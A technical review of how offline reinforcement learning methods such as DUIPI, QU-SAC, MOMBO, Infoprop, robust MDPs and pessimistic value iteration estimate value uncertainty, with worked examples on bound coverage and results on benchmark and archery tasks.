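The bound fails on RiverSwim because the swimmer keeps returning to the last state. In the extreme case, a state always returns to itself. Its only transition has probability 1, so weighting by P gives the same 3.2σr as DUIPI's weighting by P², far below the correct 20σr.

O'Donoghue and colleagues note that one can remove loops from any problem with a limited number of steps by making a separate copy of each state for every time step. Whether this corrects the variance depends on how the data are assigned to the copies. Suppose a run stays in the same state for ten steps, without discounting, and the dataset contains 100 rewards from that state with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated mean reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the estimated value, which is ten times the mean, has a standard deviation of 1.0.

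If all ten copies use the pooled estimate, the recursion adds ten variances of 0.01 and gives a standard deviation of 0.32. The copies contain no loop, but their errors are identical, so the independence condition fails. If each copy uses only the ten rewards recorded at its own time step, each variance is 0.1 and the recursion gives the correct standard deviation of 1.0. But each estimate then uses only a tenth of the data, which matters most for pairs with few visits.

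### From a bound to the exact variance

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, found the term that turns the bound into an equality. They start from a tighter local uncertainty that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is the variance, over all plausible models, of the expected value of the next state, with each state's value held at its average. In the example with two successors worth 100, it is correctly zero. If w(s) is this term, the variance U of a state's value satisfies

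U(s) = γ²·[w(s) − g(s)] + γ² Σ π(a|s)·P(s′|s,a)·U(s′).

The correction g(s) is the expected spread of the successors' errors around their average, which is also the amount by which weighting the variances by P overestimates the variance of that average. For k equally likely successors with independent errors of variance v, g is v(k − 1)/k, and subtracting it from v leaves v/k, as in DUIPI. If the errors are identical, g is zero and the full v remains.

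In their example, two probabilities are unknown. The first is 0.6 or 0.7 and the second is 0.4 or 0.5, with all four combinations equally likely. The reported figures match a setup in which a first state leads to a second state with the first probability and otherwise gives no reward. The second state gives a reward of 100 with the second probability. The first state is then worth 35, 28, 30 or 24, and the variance of these four values is 15.7. Without g, the recursion gives 21.3, which is 36% too high. With g, the local term becomes −0.6 and the result is exact.

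DUIPI would give 15.6 here. Only one successor has an uncertain value, so DUIPI drops no covariance between successors. The tighter weighting by P therefore doesn't always improve on DUIPI, even when the conditions for that weighting hold.

For the recursion to be exact, estimates for different state-action pairs must also be independent, and no state can repeat. A Dirichlet prior violates the second condition because it allows every state to follow every other. Luis and colleagues report that the recursion can then produce negative variances. In most experiments they replace negative local terms with zero, which gives a result between the exact one and the bound. For the state that returns to itself, w and g are both zero once the transition is known, and adding the reward's variance gives the same 3.2σr as before.

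The correction also needs more information than DUIPI, which uses only the successors' variances. The term g depends on how the successors' errors are related, which their variances don't show. Luis and colleagues therefore sample plausible models, compute the Q-values in each, and estimate w and g from the sample. But the variance of the Q-values can be estimated directly from the same sample, without a recursion or the assumption that steps are independent.

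They compared the two in a gridworld of seven connected rooms, where the learner had to explore. The direct variance was larger than the recursion's and led to slower learning. This is weak evidence about which was more accurate, because the learner can revisit states in the rooms, and a recursion of this kind can underestimate the variance when there are loops.

### An ensemble of neural networks

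For problems with continuous states, Luis and colleagues replace the sampled tables with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same data. Each network is a model that predicts the next state and reward, and each has its own critic, a second network that learns Q-values from trajectories simulated with that model. The models and critics tend to disagree where the data are sparse, so the method uses their disagreement as a proxy for model uncertainty.

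In theory, the recursion uses the variance of the average critic's value at the next states that the different models predict. In practice, this variance was often around 0.001, too small to train a network on, even where the critics disagreed strongly. Luis and colleagues therefore use the variance of the critics' own Q-values at (s,a). That variance already includes the uncertainty of all later steps, which the recursion then adds again at each step. If the critics had the correct standard deviation of 20σr for the state that returns to itself, the recursion would give 61σr. The assumption of independence across time now makes the result too large rather than too small.

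Their policy, QU-SAC, maximises the average Q-value minus a multiple of the resulting standard deviation. They tested it on D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded behaviour. The twelve datasets come from three simulated robots (a hopping leg, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah"), each controlled by policies of four quality levels. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table gives the average over all twelve datasets.

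| Method | How it is cautious | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, published results | subtracts the models' predicted spread from the reward | 49.4 |
| MOPO, rerun by Luis and colleagues | same | 66.8 |
| COMBO | lowers the values of unfamiliar actions | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | trains the model to make the policy look bad | 68.7 |
| QU-SAC | variance recursion over an ensemble | 70.2 |
| CBOP | combines value estimates by their uncertainty | 79.3 |

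These results don't show that passing variances through a recursion is better than other kinds of caution. COMBO and RAMBO estimate no uncertainty at all and come within four points of QU-SAC, while two versions of MOPO differ by 17. CBOP, which estimates uncertainty without such a recursion, scores nine points higher than QU-SAC. Tests without a common safeguard, which takes the lower of two critics' values, support the recursion more directly. In these tests, QU-SAC scored 70.4 and beat the other variance estimates by a wide margin on the hopper datasets.

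The exact recursion was not part of these comparisons, since the offline scores all come from the substitute.

### Passing a distribution through the value network

*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) propagates uncertainty inside the critic. Its model predicts the next state as a normal distribution, and the critic's value varies over that distribution. MOBILE, an earlier method, estimates this variation by drawing ten next states, computing the critic's value for each and taking the variance. Ten draws determine a standard deviation only to within about 25%, so the penalty changes from one update to the next.

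Akgül and colleagues argue that this noise slows learning and forces users to choose a larger multiple of the standard deviation than they would otherwise need, which makes the policy too cautious. Their method, MOMBO, draws no samples. It passes a mean and a variance through the network one layer at a time, a technique called moment matching:

1. A unit that adds up its inputs with weights θ has a mean of Σθμ and a variance of Σθ²σ².
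2. The network then replaces negative results with zero. The mean and variance after this step have a known formula, and the method treats the outcome as a normal distribution again.

After the last layer, the target for the Q-value is r + γμ − βγσ, where β plays the role of ξ.

Step 1 squares the weights, which applies DUIPI's approximation to the layers of a network. It keeps only variances and treats the units of each layer as independent, although they all depend on the same uncertain state. Consider a network with two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit has a variance of 0.34, so moment matching gives 0.68 whether the last layer adds or subtracts them. The true variance is 1 for the difference, which is x, and 0.36 for the sum, which is |x|. Akgül and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that keeping the covariances takes far more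 computation without a matching gain in results.

MOMBO drops the independence assumption across time steps. It subtracts a penalty in every update, so the penalties add up linearly over time, as in DUIPI-QM. It also treats the critic as exact and counts any environment randomness in the predicted next state as model uncertainty.

One of their arguments is weak. They present it as an advantage that moment matching gives a much smaller variance than sampling, in an illustration where the critic's values stay widely spread even with 10,000 sampled next states. That spread is a property of the critic and the predicted distribution, so more samples should measure it better without shrinking it. With 10,000 samples the error in a standard deviation is normally below 1%, so the much smaller variance more likely comes from the moment-matching approximation.

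The benchmark results use the same twelve D4RL datasets, with four repetitions each. The second column averages the score over all of training, so faster learning raises it. The last column uses separate datasets in which only 1% of the data came from a good policy.

| Method | Final score | Average during training | 1% good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 67.6 | 57.5 | 27.9 |
| MOBILE | 79.8 | 67.7 | 32.4 |
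| MOMBO | 79.5 | 70.5 | 37.0 |

MOMBO learns faster than MOBILE and ends at the same level. The last column is more relevant to batch reinforcement learning because all methods used the same fixed penalty there. On D4RL, researchers have tuned penalties by trial and error, which a user with only a fixed dataset can't do.

Akgül and colleagues also measured how often each penalty was at least as large as the error in the Bellman update, which their theory requires for every state-action pair. MOMBO's penalty was large enough more often than the other two on nine of the twelve datasets, but it was large enough in at least half of the cases on only four. On average, all three penalties were smaller than the errors. By this measure, the methods were not cautious enough, which does not fit the claim that sampling leads to excessive caution.

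### Tracking the error of simulated trajectories

Learned models are also used to simulate trajectories for training a policy. Errors accumulate along these trajectories because each step starts from a state that the previous step may have predicted wrongly. The usual procedure picks a random ensemble member at each step and samples the next state from its prediction, which mixes the environment's randomness with the models' disagreement.

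Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the environment's randomness from the models' disagreement with a method called Infoprop. It treats the drawn state as a noisy measurement of the state the real system would have reached. If the randomness and the disagreement each have a standard deviation of 1, a state drawn the usual way has a standard deviation of 1.41. Infoprop then moves the draw halfway back towards the ensemble's average and adds noise with a variance of 0.5, which brings the total standard deviation back to 1.

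The uncertainty that remains about the real state, given the sampled state, measures how much information the rollout loses to model error at that step. Infoprop sums this loss along the trajectory and stops when either the latest step's loss or the total exceeds a limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues set both limits from the model's uncertainty on recorded transitions.

Infoprop draws a new model error at every step, as DUIPI in effect does, so it doesn't represent an error that repeats. The tested version ignores correlations between state dimensions. Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is unbiased wherever it allows the model to be used, so it cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

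In tests on simulated robots, Frauenknecht and colleagues could run trajectories of up to 100 steps for the hopper, compared with about ten for two earlier methods, and the simulated states stayed closer to the real ones. Their method matched or outperformed the best earlier method on several tasks, but learning was unstable on the most complex robot, a humanoid. In all these tests, the learner could collect new data. A follow-up, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), again finds that trajectories generated in the usual way overstate the environment's randomness as errors accumulate.

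For a policy learned from fixed data, Infoprop does only part of what the earlier methods do. It removes the model's uncertainty from the simulated states, which also removes the spread that σQ is meant to measure. It is cautious only in that it stops simulations early, so it doesn't penalize an uncertain action that stays within the limits.

### Work from 2026

The scores above date from 2023 and 2024. Several papers from 2026 change which uncertainty the learner computes.

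*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) accounts for the covariance between the value estimates of two actions in the same state, which DUIPI drops. It extends ReBRAC, a method that keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions. Each critic evaluates both the policy's action and the recorded action, and the method estimates uncertainty as the variance of the difference across critics. Errors shared by both values cancel. If each Q-value has a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.9, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 2.8. The uncertainty in the difference is closer to what a planner needs when deciding whether to depart from the baseline policy.

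*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies early stopping to fixed datasets. Five prediction heads, each trained on its own resampled version of the data, predict the next state, and the simulation ends when their disagreement passes a fixed threshold. The heads share one network, so an error in it can affect all five in the same way without making them disagree.

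Two other papers work with whole models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalties computed separately for each state-action pair don't account for uncertainty about the transition dynamics, and it builds that uncertainty into the objective. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples a plausible transition model for each Bellman update. It proves that, for a fixed distribution over models, the expected update leads to the policy's value in the average model.

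Redrawing the model in this way therefore adds no caution by itself, so any caution has to come from how the learner chooses the distribution. By contrast, each of Hans's 1,000 sampled models stays fixed while he evaluates the policy in it, so its errors repeat at every visit instead of averaging out.

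## What the lower value guarantees, compared with robust methods

Q − ξσQ ranks actions, but its inventors also meant it as a probable lower bound on the true value in the real system. An operator deciding whether to run a new policy on a turbine wants a number that the true value exceeds with, say, 99% probability. Hans and Udluft state that the true Q-value exceeds Q − ξσQ with probability F(ξ), where F depends on how the errors are distributed. For normal errors, F is the standard normal distribution function, and ξ = 2.33 gives 0.99. Scholl and colleagues print the probability as 1 − F(ξ), which would make a larger ξ less safe. This must be a slip, because they use ξ = 2.33 for a bound that holds in 99% of cases.

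The coverage is the probability that the true value really does lie above the stated lower value. It equals F(ξ) only under several conditions.

### Linear approximation and normal errors

Uncertainty propagation treats the Q-values as a linear function of the errors in P and R. Mannor and colleagues (2004) showed that the neglected terms shrink quickly if the error in the transition matrix is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.053 at γ = 0.95. If one measures this error by summing the absolute errors in each row, a state with two equally likely successors needs about 1,400 visits for its row to meet the condition in 95% of datasets. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the approximation can also work with less data.

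Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, proved that for a fixed policy the bias shrinks like 1/N and the standard deviation like 1/√N, where N is the visit count of the rarest state-action pair that the policy uses, so with enough data the bias is negligible. They tested the resulting intervals on the mail-order data described earlier. They split the records into 250 parts of about 657,000 each, estimated the value of the company's existing policy from each part, and counted how often the value from the complete data lay within two estimated standard deviations of the estimate from that part.

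For normal errors, this should happen about 95% of the time. It happened 94.8% of the time at γ = 0.95 and 92.2% at γ = 0.996, where the bias was no longer small. A statistical test detected no departure from normality.

The test was easy because each part held about 10,000 records per state, and the researchers drew individual records instead of complete customer histories, which made the draws independent. Coverage can be lower for rarely visited pairs. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and after each step it keeps running with probability 0.95. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 10.3. If the probability is estimated from observed frequencies, the full-covariance method with ξ = 2.33 has an exact coverage of 72% with 25 recorded steps, 96% with 100, and about 99% with 1,000. The misses at 25 steps are the datasets with no breakdown, which give an estimated variance of zero and a lower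 value of 20.

Chebyshev's inequality, which Mannor and colleagues' earlier paper mentions, holds for every distribution, not only the normal. Its one-sided version guarantees coverage of at least ξ²/(1 + ξ²), provided that Q and σQ are the correct mean and standard deviation of the true value given the data. This is 84% for ξ = 2.33. Guaranteeing 99% requires ξ = 9.95, which makes the penalty more than four times as large.

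### Coverage lost with the covariances

DUIPI drops the covariances, so its standard deviations are too low in many problems. If σQ is too low by a factor k, subtracting 2.33σQ lowers the value by only 2.33/k true standard deviations, and the coverage falls to F(2.33/k). The table applies this to examples from the section on the diagonal approximation, assuming that every other condition holds.

| Example | σQ too low by a factor of | Coverage at ξ = 2.33 |
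|---|---|---|
| No error in σQ | 1 | 99% |
| Loop of fifty states | 1.08 | 98% |
| Four successors with the same future | 2 | 88% |
| Random choice among five actions with the same future | 2.2 | 85% |
| State that returns to itself, γ = 0.95 | 6.2 | 65% |
| State that returns to itself, γ = 0.99 | 14.1 | 57% |
| Five layers of branching into four states | 32 | 53% |

If the penalty is set so that the true value should fall below the lower value in one case in a hundred, it will do so in one case in eight when σQ is half what it should be, and in about one in three for the state that returns to itself at γ = 0.95. Underestimating σQ cannot by itself reduce coverage below 50%, because an unbiased normal estimate with no penalty is too high only half the time. Restoring 99% coverage for the self-returning state would take ξ = 14.5, but nobody knows the right factor in advance for a real problem.

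Where DUIPI's σQ is too high, the coverage exceeds 99% and the lower value is needlessly pessimistic. In the earlier example of two successors both worth exactly 100, DUIPI's lower value after 26 visits is 67.

### The prior

If the learner starts from a prior, the 99% probability instead holds on average over all systems drawn from that prior, and it can fail badly for the one system the learner faces. Schneegass and colleagues call it crucial that the prior represents the user's belief.

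This example again uses 100 states whose values have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and it ignores rewards and discounting. An action always leads to a state worth 40, and the dataset contains this transition twice. With the recommended prior, α = 0.04, the estimated value is 46.7 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the lower value at ξ = 2.33 is 38.4, which is below the true value of 40. With the flat prior, α = 1, the estimate is 49.8 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the lower value is 47.5. The user would need ξ = 10 to bring it below 40.

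The prior matters less as the data grow. Mannor and colleagues also derived Bayesian versions of their 2007 formulas, which were almost identical to the frequentist ones unless the prior was informative.

### One pair or all of them

The claim also applies to each state-action pair separately. A problem with 25 states and five actions has 125 lower values. At ξ = 2.33, an average of 1.25 of them exceed their true values, and if the errors were independent, all 125 would be at or below their true values in only 28% of datasets. For a fixed policy the errors are usually positively correlated, which raises this percentage, but the method does not compute the actual figure.

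A simple remedy is to use the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several statements fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 125 values may fail with probability 0.00008, which requires ξ = 3.8. The penalty is then about 60% larger than at ξ = 2.33, a modest increase. An operator who only wants the value of one finished policy from a known starting state can still use ξ = 2.33, because only one value has to hold.

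### A policy chosen from the same data

Suppose a state offers 100 equally good actions, and the estimate of each has an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. For any action picked in advance, Q − 2.33σQ is below the true value 99% of the time. But the planner picks the action with the highest estimate, and that action's lower value exceeds the true value whenever any of the 100 lower values does. The coverage therefore falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

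This is the frequentist reading, in which the real system is fixed and the dataset is random. In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed and the real system is a random draw from those that remain plausible. Each policy's lower value then holds with 99% probability given the dataset. The planner's choice depends only on the dataset, so the same probability applies to the policy it chooses, with no correction needed for the selection.

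A variant of the example shows how both readings can be right. Let the true values of the 100 actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let each estimate have an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is about 3.5 on average, but the true value of that action is only about 1.8. The frequentist lower value is 3.5 − 2.33 = 1.2, which is below the true value in roughly three out of four cases. A learner who knows the distribution of the true values halves every estimate. For the action with the highest estimate, this gives a mean of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the resulting lower value of 0.1 is below the true value in exactly 99% of cases.

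DUIPI's protection comes entirely from the prior, so it has no protection when it uses observed frequencies. A Dirichlet prior pulls the estimated values of rarely tried actions towards the average value of all states, which may or may not be close to their true values.

Mannor and colleagues measured this selection effect in the mail-order data. They derived the best mailing policy from 1% of the records, about 1.6 million, and estimated its value from the same records. On average, this estimate exceeded the one from the remaining records by 6.3% of the best achievable value. With 20% of the records and γ = 0.95, the excess was 1.8%. They warn that their variance formula doesn't apply to a policy chosen this way.

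Their remedy is to divide the data, derive the policy from one part, and estimate P, R and the variance afresh from the other, so that the policy doesn't depend on the data used to evaluate it. Putting more data in the first part improves the policy, while putting more in the second narrows the interval. This works well with millions of records. In the border regions that worried the Siemens researchers, a state-action pair with a single record ends up in only one part, so it often can't be estimated from the second.

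### Value and improvement

Operators usually want to know whether a new policy is at least as good as the baseline. DUIPI's lower value, even if correct, does not answer this by itself because it concerns only the new policy. The usual criterion, stated by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value must be no lower than the baseline's true value minus a tolerance ζ. If the baseline has run for a long time, its average recorded reward gives its value fairly accurately, and a new policy whose lower value exceeds that figure is an improvement with the stated probability.

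A new policy can be better than the baseline even if its lower value is below the baseline's value. Suppose both policies lead to the same state, whose value has a standard deviation of 5, and the new policy avoids a known loss of 1 on the way there, so it is better in every plausible model. At ξ = 2.33, its lower value is still 10.65 below the baseline's estimated value, because the penalty includes the uncertainty that both policies share. Cancelling the shared part requires the covariance between the two values, which DUIPI drops.

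Some methods also need to know the baseline policy itself, and this may be missing when people made the decisions. Simão and colleagues prove how much it costs to estimate it from the data. For N recorded runs, the tolerance ζ grows by

(2Rmax/(1 − γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′))/(2N)),

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward, and the failure probability grows by 2δ′. With 25 states, five actions, γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.025, Rmax = 1 and 1,000 runs, the extra tolerance is 17.7, on a scale where values lie between −20 and 20.

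### The robust argument

Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, and independently Garud Iyengar, worked out the theory of robust MDPs in the early 2000s. It leads to a lower value by a different route:

1. Around the estimated model, build an ambiguity set that contains the real model with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For a given policy, find its worst value over all models in the set.
3. If the real model is in the set, the policy's true value cannot be lower than this worst value.

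Whether the set contains the real model does not depend on the policy. If the set contains the real model, the bound holds for every policy and every starting state at once. The planner can therefore search every deterministic policy, of which there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ in a problem with 25 states and five actions, and pick any one without weakening the guarantee. The argument needs no prior, normal distribution or linear approximation.

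If the set limits the errors of each state-action pair separately, planning stays easy. The Bellman update takes the lowest expected value that any permitted list of transition probabilities gives:

Q(s,a) ← min over permitted P of Σ P(s′)·[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

A commonly used set contains every list of probabilities whose absolute differences from the estimated ones add up to at most a radius e, called the L1 radius. The worst list moves probability e/2 from the best successors to the worst state.

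The worst-case calculation handles two cases that DUIPI gets wrong. The permitted probabilities sum to one, so if an action has two possible successors, both worth 100, its worst value is exactly 100. And if a state returns to itself and its estimated mean reward may be too high by e, its worst value is e/(1 − γ) below the estimated value, which is correct because the error repeats at every step.

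In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues used such a set to rule out unsafe actions. They gave every transition probability an interval whose half-width is √(log(2/δT)/(2N(s,a))), from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent draws from a known range. They set δT by dividing the total failure probability δ evenly among all transitions, so by the union bound all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state, they computed the worst-case probability of reaching a target without passing through a dangerous state.

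These guarantees depend on assumptions too. The recorded transitions must be independent draws, so a state description that omits something relevant invalidates the guarantees, as it does a variance. Galesloot and colleagues also assume that the user knows which transitions are possible. Hoeffding's inequality and the variance formulas both treat the visit count as fixed, although in a recorded run it depends on where earlier actions led.

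### The price of covering every policy

Scholl and colleagues give a formula for the L1 radius that covers all state-action pairs at once:

e = √((2/N) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ)).

For 25 states, five actions, N = 1,000 visits and δ = 0.05, the L1 radius of the robust uncertainty set is 0.23. The worst model in the set can therefore move about 0.11 of the probability from the best successor state to the worst, which lowers the value by 0.11 times the difference between their values. For an average over 1,000 draws, 2.33 standard deviations is at most 0.037 times that difference, so the robust penalty for a single step is about three times this maximum.

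The logarithm is 25.8, of which 17.3 comes from the factor 2²⁵. This factor counts the ways of dividing the 25 successors into good and bad ones. The bound has to hold for every such division because the states' values depend on the policy. If the user knows that each action has only four possible successors, the factor shrinks to 2⁴ and the penalty to 0.075.

The absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2. In the 25-state problem, the radius exceeds 2 for any state-action pair with fewer than 13 visits, so the set includes every distribution over next states, and the planner assumes that the action leads straight to the worst state. This is a safe way to treat untried actions, whereas a Dirichlet prior makes them look like moves to a typical state. But it also ignores up to 12 records for each rarely visited pair.

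The effect of assuming the worst model grows over many steps. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and all 1,000 of its recorded transitions lead back to it. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 20 in the estimated model. If, in the worst model, the system moves to a worthless dead end with probability 0.114 at every step, the lower value is 6.3. Much of this drop comes from the crude shape of the set. With δ = 0.05 still shared among 125 pairs, an exact upper limit on the failure probability after 1,000 successes is 0.8%, which gives a lower value of 17.4.

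An uncertainty set that bounds the error of each state-action pair separately allows every pair to have its worst error at once, which is very unlikely when the errors are independent. Simão and colleagues report that robust planning tends to produce needlessly conservative policies. The policy with the best worst-case value may fall short of the baseline, and maximising the worst-case margin over the baseline is NP-hard.

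The constants in such proofs matter in practice. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) keeps the baseline's action probabilities for every state-action pair with fewer than a chosen number of visits, and its proof uses the same L1 radius. Scholl and colleagues computed how many visits it needs in the 25-state river problem to guarantee a value no more than 8 below the baseline's. They report 1,832,114 visits per pair for δ = 0.05, but that figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. The correct figure is about 2.07 million, and either number is too large for the method to be practical.

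### Penalties with a proof

Pessimistic value iteration, which Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang published in 2021, lies between the two approaches. Like the simple penalties described earlier, it subtracts an amount Γ(s,a) from the Q-value in every Bellman update. It adds the requirement that, with probability 1 − δ, Γ is at least as large as the error that the estimates cause in that update, for every state-action pair at once.

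The guarantee then follows by induction, working backwards from the last step. If the values of the successor states are not overestimated, and Γ is at least as large as the error of the current update, the new Q-value is not overestimated either. The computed value is therefore a lower bound on the true value of the returned policy. As in the robust case, this holds even though the planner chose the policy from the same data, and it does not require a prior or normally distributed errors.

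Jin and his co-authors also bound how far the policy can fall short of the best one. For problems with a limited number of steps, the shortfall is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. The data therefore only have to cover the state-action pairs that the best policy visits, because penalties on other pairs don't affect the bound, however large they are. DUIPI has no comparable guarantee. Its claim covers only the value of the chosen policy, so a much better policy may have been available.

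For table-based problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a suitable Γ. With 25 states, five actions, 1,000 visits to each state-action pair and δ = 0.05, Γ is 0.065 times the range of values, compared with 0.037 for 2.33 standard deviations and 0.11 for the L1 set. It is smaller than the L1 penalty because it covers only the one list of state values that the update uses. That list must not depend on the records for the pair being updated. One way to ensure this is to use a separate portion of the data for each step. With 20 steps, however, each portion has only 50 of the 1,000 visits, and the penalty rises to about 0.3 times the range.

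In practice, users choose much smaller penalties than the guarantees require. Scholl and colleagues tested RaMDP, which subtracts κ/√N(s,a) from each reward, and found that κ = 2 worked best on the river problem. Returns there can range from 0 to 80, so a penalty that satisfies Hoeffding's inequality needs κ of about 157. The proof therefore covers the form of the penalty but not the size that performs well. The same is true of DUIPI. It did best on this problem with ξ = 0.5, for which even the normal formula gives only 69% coverage.

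### Testing the bounds

Scholl and colleagues tested these guarantees directly, again on the river problem. The river has 25 squares, and the boat earns more the closer it is to the waterfall but starts again upstream if it goes over. The baseline steers towards the middle of the river, takes a random action 20% of the time, and has a value of 29.5 at γ = 0.95. The researchers generated 10,000 datasets of each size, set every method to a 99% guarantee, and compared the bounds with the true values of the learned policies, which they could compute exactly.

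They compared DUIPI at ξ = 2.33 with their own method, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which limits how far the new policy can depart from the baseline and allows larger changes for state-action pairs with more visits. Its guarantee is relative to the baseline, with a margin that the user sets in advance. Here the margin is 8 below the baseline, so the bound is 21.5 for every dataset size. The table shows the version of this method that also accounts for the variance of the recorded returns, and that version did better with large datasets. The 1%-CVaR is the average true value over the worst 1% of the runs.

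| Recorded steps | DUIPI's bound | DUIPI, 1%-CVaR | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| 10,000 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 50,000 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| 100,000 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| 500,000 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 35.4 |

The bounds held in every run. But DUIPI's bound reached the baseline's value of 29.5 only at 100,000 steps, an average of 800 for each of the 125 state-action pairs. With less data, the bound could not guarantee an improvement. Up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI hardly improved on the baseline, since it returned the same policy without the random actions. When the required confidence was 99.9% instead of 99%, it did this for all datasets below 500,000 steps.

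With exactly 99% coverage, DUIPI's bound would have failed in about 100 of every 10,000 runs. It failed less often, and Scholl and colleagues conclude that the bounds may be too loose. This is surprising, because DUIPI can lose a lot of variance, which should make the bound fail too often. The likely explanation is DUIPI's other error, which makes σQ too high when all values are far from zero, as they are here.

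A rough calculation supports this. With 5,000 steps spread evenly over the 25 squares, the baseline's preferred action in each square has about 170 visits. If that action has five equally likely successors, all worth the same value of about 29, DUIPI still gives it a standard deviation of 2.0. The bound of 25.2 for a policy worth 29.7 implies a standard deviation of 1.9. The gap between the bound and the policy's value shrinks from 4.5 to 3.2 and 1.5 as the data grow to 10,000 and 50,000 steps, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

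If so, subtracting about 1.5 from every reward would bring the values close to zero and remove most of this accidental safety margin. Scholl and colleagues did not try this.

The proof for their own method also has a gap, because it assumes that the recorded returns for each pair are independent. In one continuous run, returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards.

There were no failures in 10,000 runs, so the failure rate for this river, baseline and dataset size is very probably below 0.03%. But the runs differ only in their random draws, so they give no evidence about other systems. The table of lost coverage suggests that DUIPI's bound is most likely to fail when a controller holds a plant in one state for long periods and rewards are measured from a typical level, so that the values lie near zero.

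## How the policies performed in experiments

The lower bound on a policy's value can be correct even when the policy earns little, and loose even when the policy is good. Most published experiments therefore use small simulated problems, where researchers can run every learned policy and record its true reward.

### Archery

Schneegass and colleagues tested the full-covariance method on an archer's target with 25 squares. In each step the archer either moves the aim by one square or shoots. A shot hits with probability 0.5 when aimed at the middle and 0.06 when aimed at a corner. In one version, another action replaces the chosen one a quarter of the time, and the best policy earns 0.31 per step. In the other, the aim moves exactly as intended, and the best policy earns 0.5. The data came from short episodes of random actions. The table gives the average reward per step over 50 trials.

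| Version | Recorded steps | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Random moves | 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Random moves | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Random moves | 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Exact moves | 100 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
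| Exact moves | 500 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Exact moves | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Exact moves | 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In every row, moderate caution earned more on average in the real problem, even though a cautious planner gives up expected reward in the estimated model. With 500 steps and random moves, ξ = 1 raised the average from 0.17 to 0.25.

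The reason is the border phenomenon from the first section. Sixteen of the 25 squares lie on the border, where random exploration seldom goes. If the archer shot once from each of them, at least one shot would hit in 95% of datasets, and the estimated hit rate for that square would be 1. An ordinary planner moves there and keeps shooting, although no border square has a true hit rate above 0.28. If a border square has two hits in three shots and the middle has 50 in 100, ordinary planning prefers the border because its estimated hit rate is 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the middle. At ξ = 1, the lower confidence values are 0.33 and 0.45, so the planner stays in the middle.

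More data can temporarily hurt an ordinary planner, because a larger dataset contains more lucky hits from the border. With exact moves, its average fell from 0.35 at 100 steps to 0.32 at 500. Hans repeated the archery test with 1,000 trials per setting and saw the same pattern. Performance levelled off and then dropped as the data grew, and it recovered only when the border squares had enough shots for reliable estimates.

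With 100 steps and ξ = 2 or more, the policies for the version with random moves earned only 0.04 or 0.05, about as much as an archer who picks actions at random would earn. A hundred steps cannot cover all 125 state-action pairs, so nearly all estimates are very uncertain. A shot that hit once in two tries has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At ξ = 2 its lower confidence value is −0.5. This ranks the shot below an action that has never earned anything, so the planner probably stops shooting.

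The collapse may depend on the details of the estimates. Hans used a Dirichlet prior with α = 0.001, and in his test the policies for ξ = 1 and ξ = 2 performed about as well as ordinary planning, or slightly better, below 100 steps.

### Gas turbine control

Schneegass and his co-authors also applied the method to gas turbine control, where they again expected a border phenomenon. They described the turbine by four continuous quantities and divided each into four, five or six intervals, which gives 256, 625 or 1,296 states. Each dataset had 10,000 observations. The results are again averages over 50 trials that started from different operating points.

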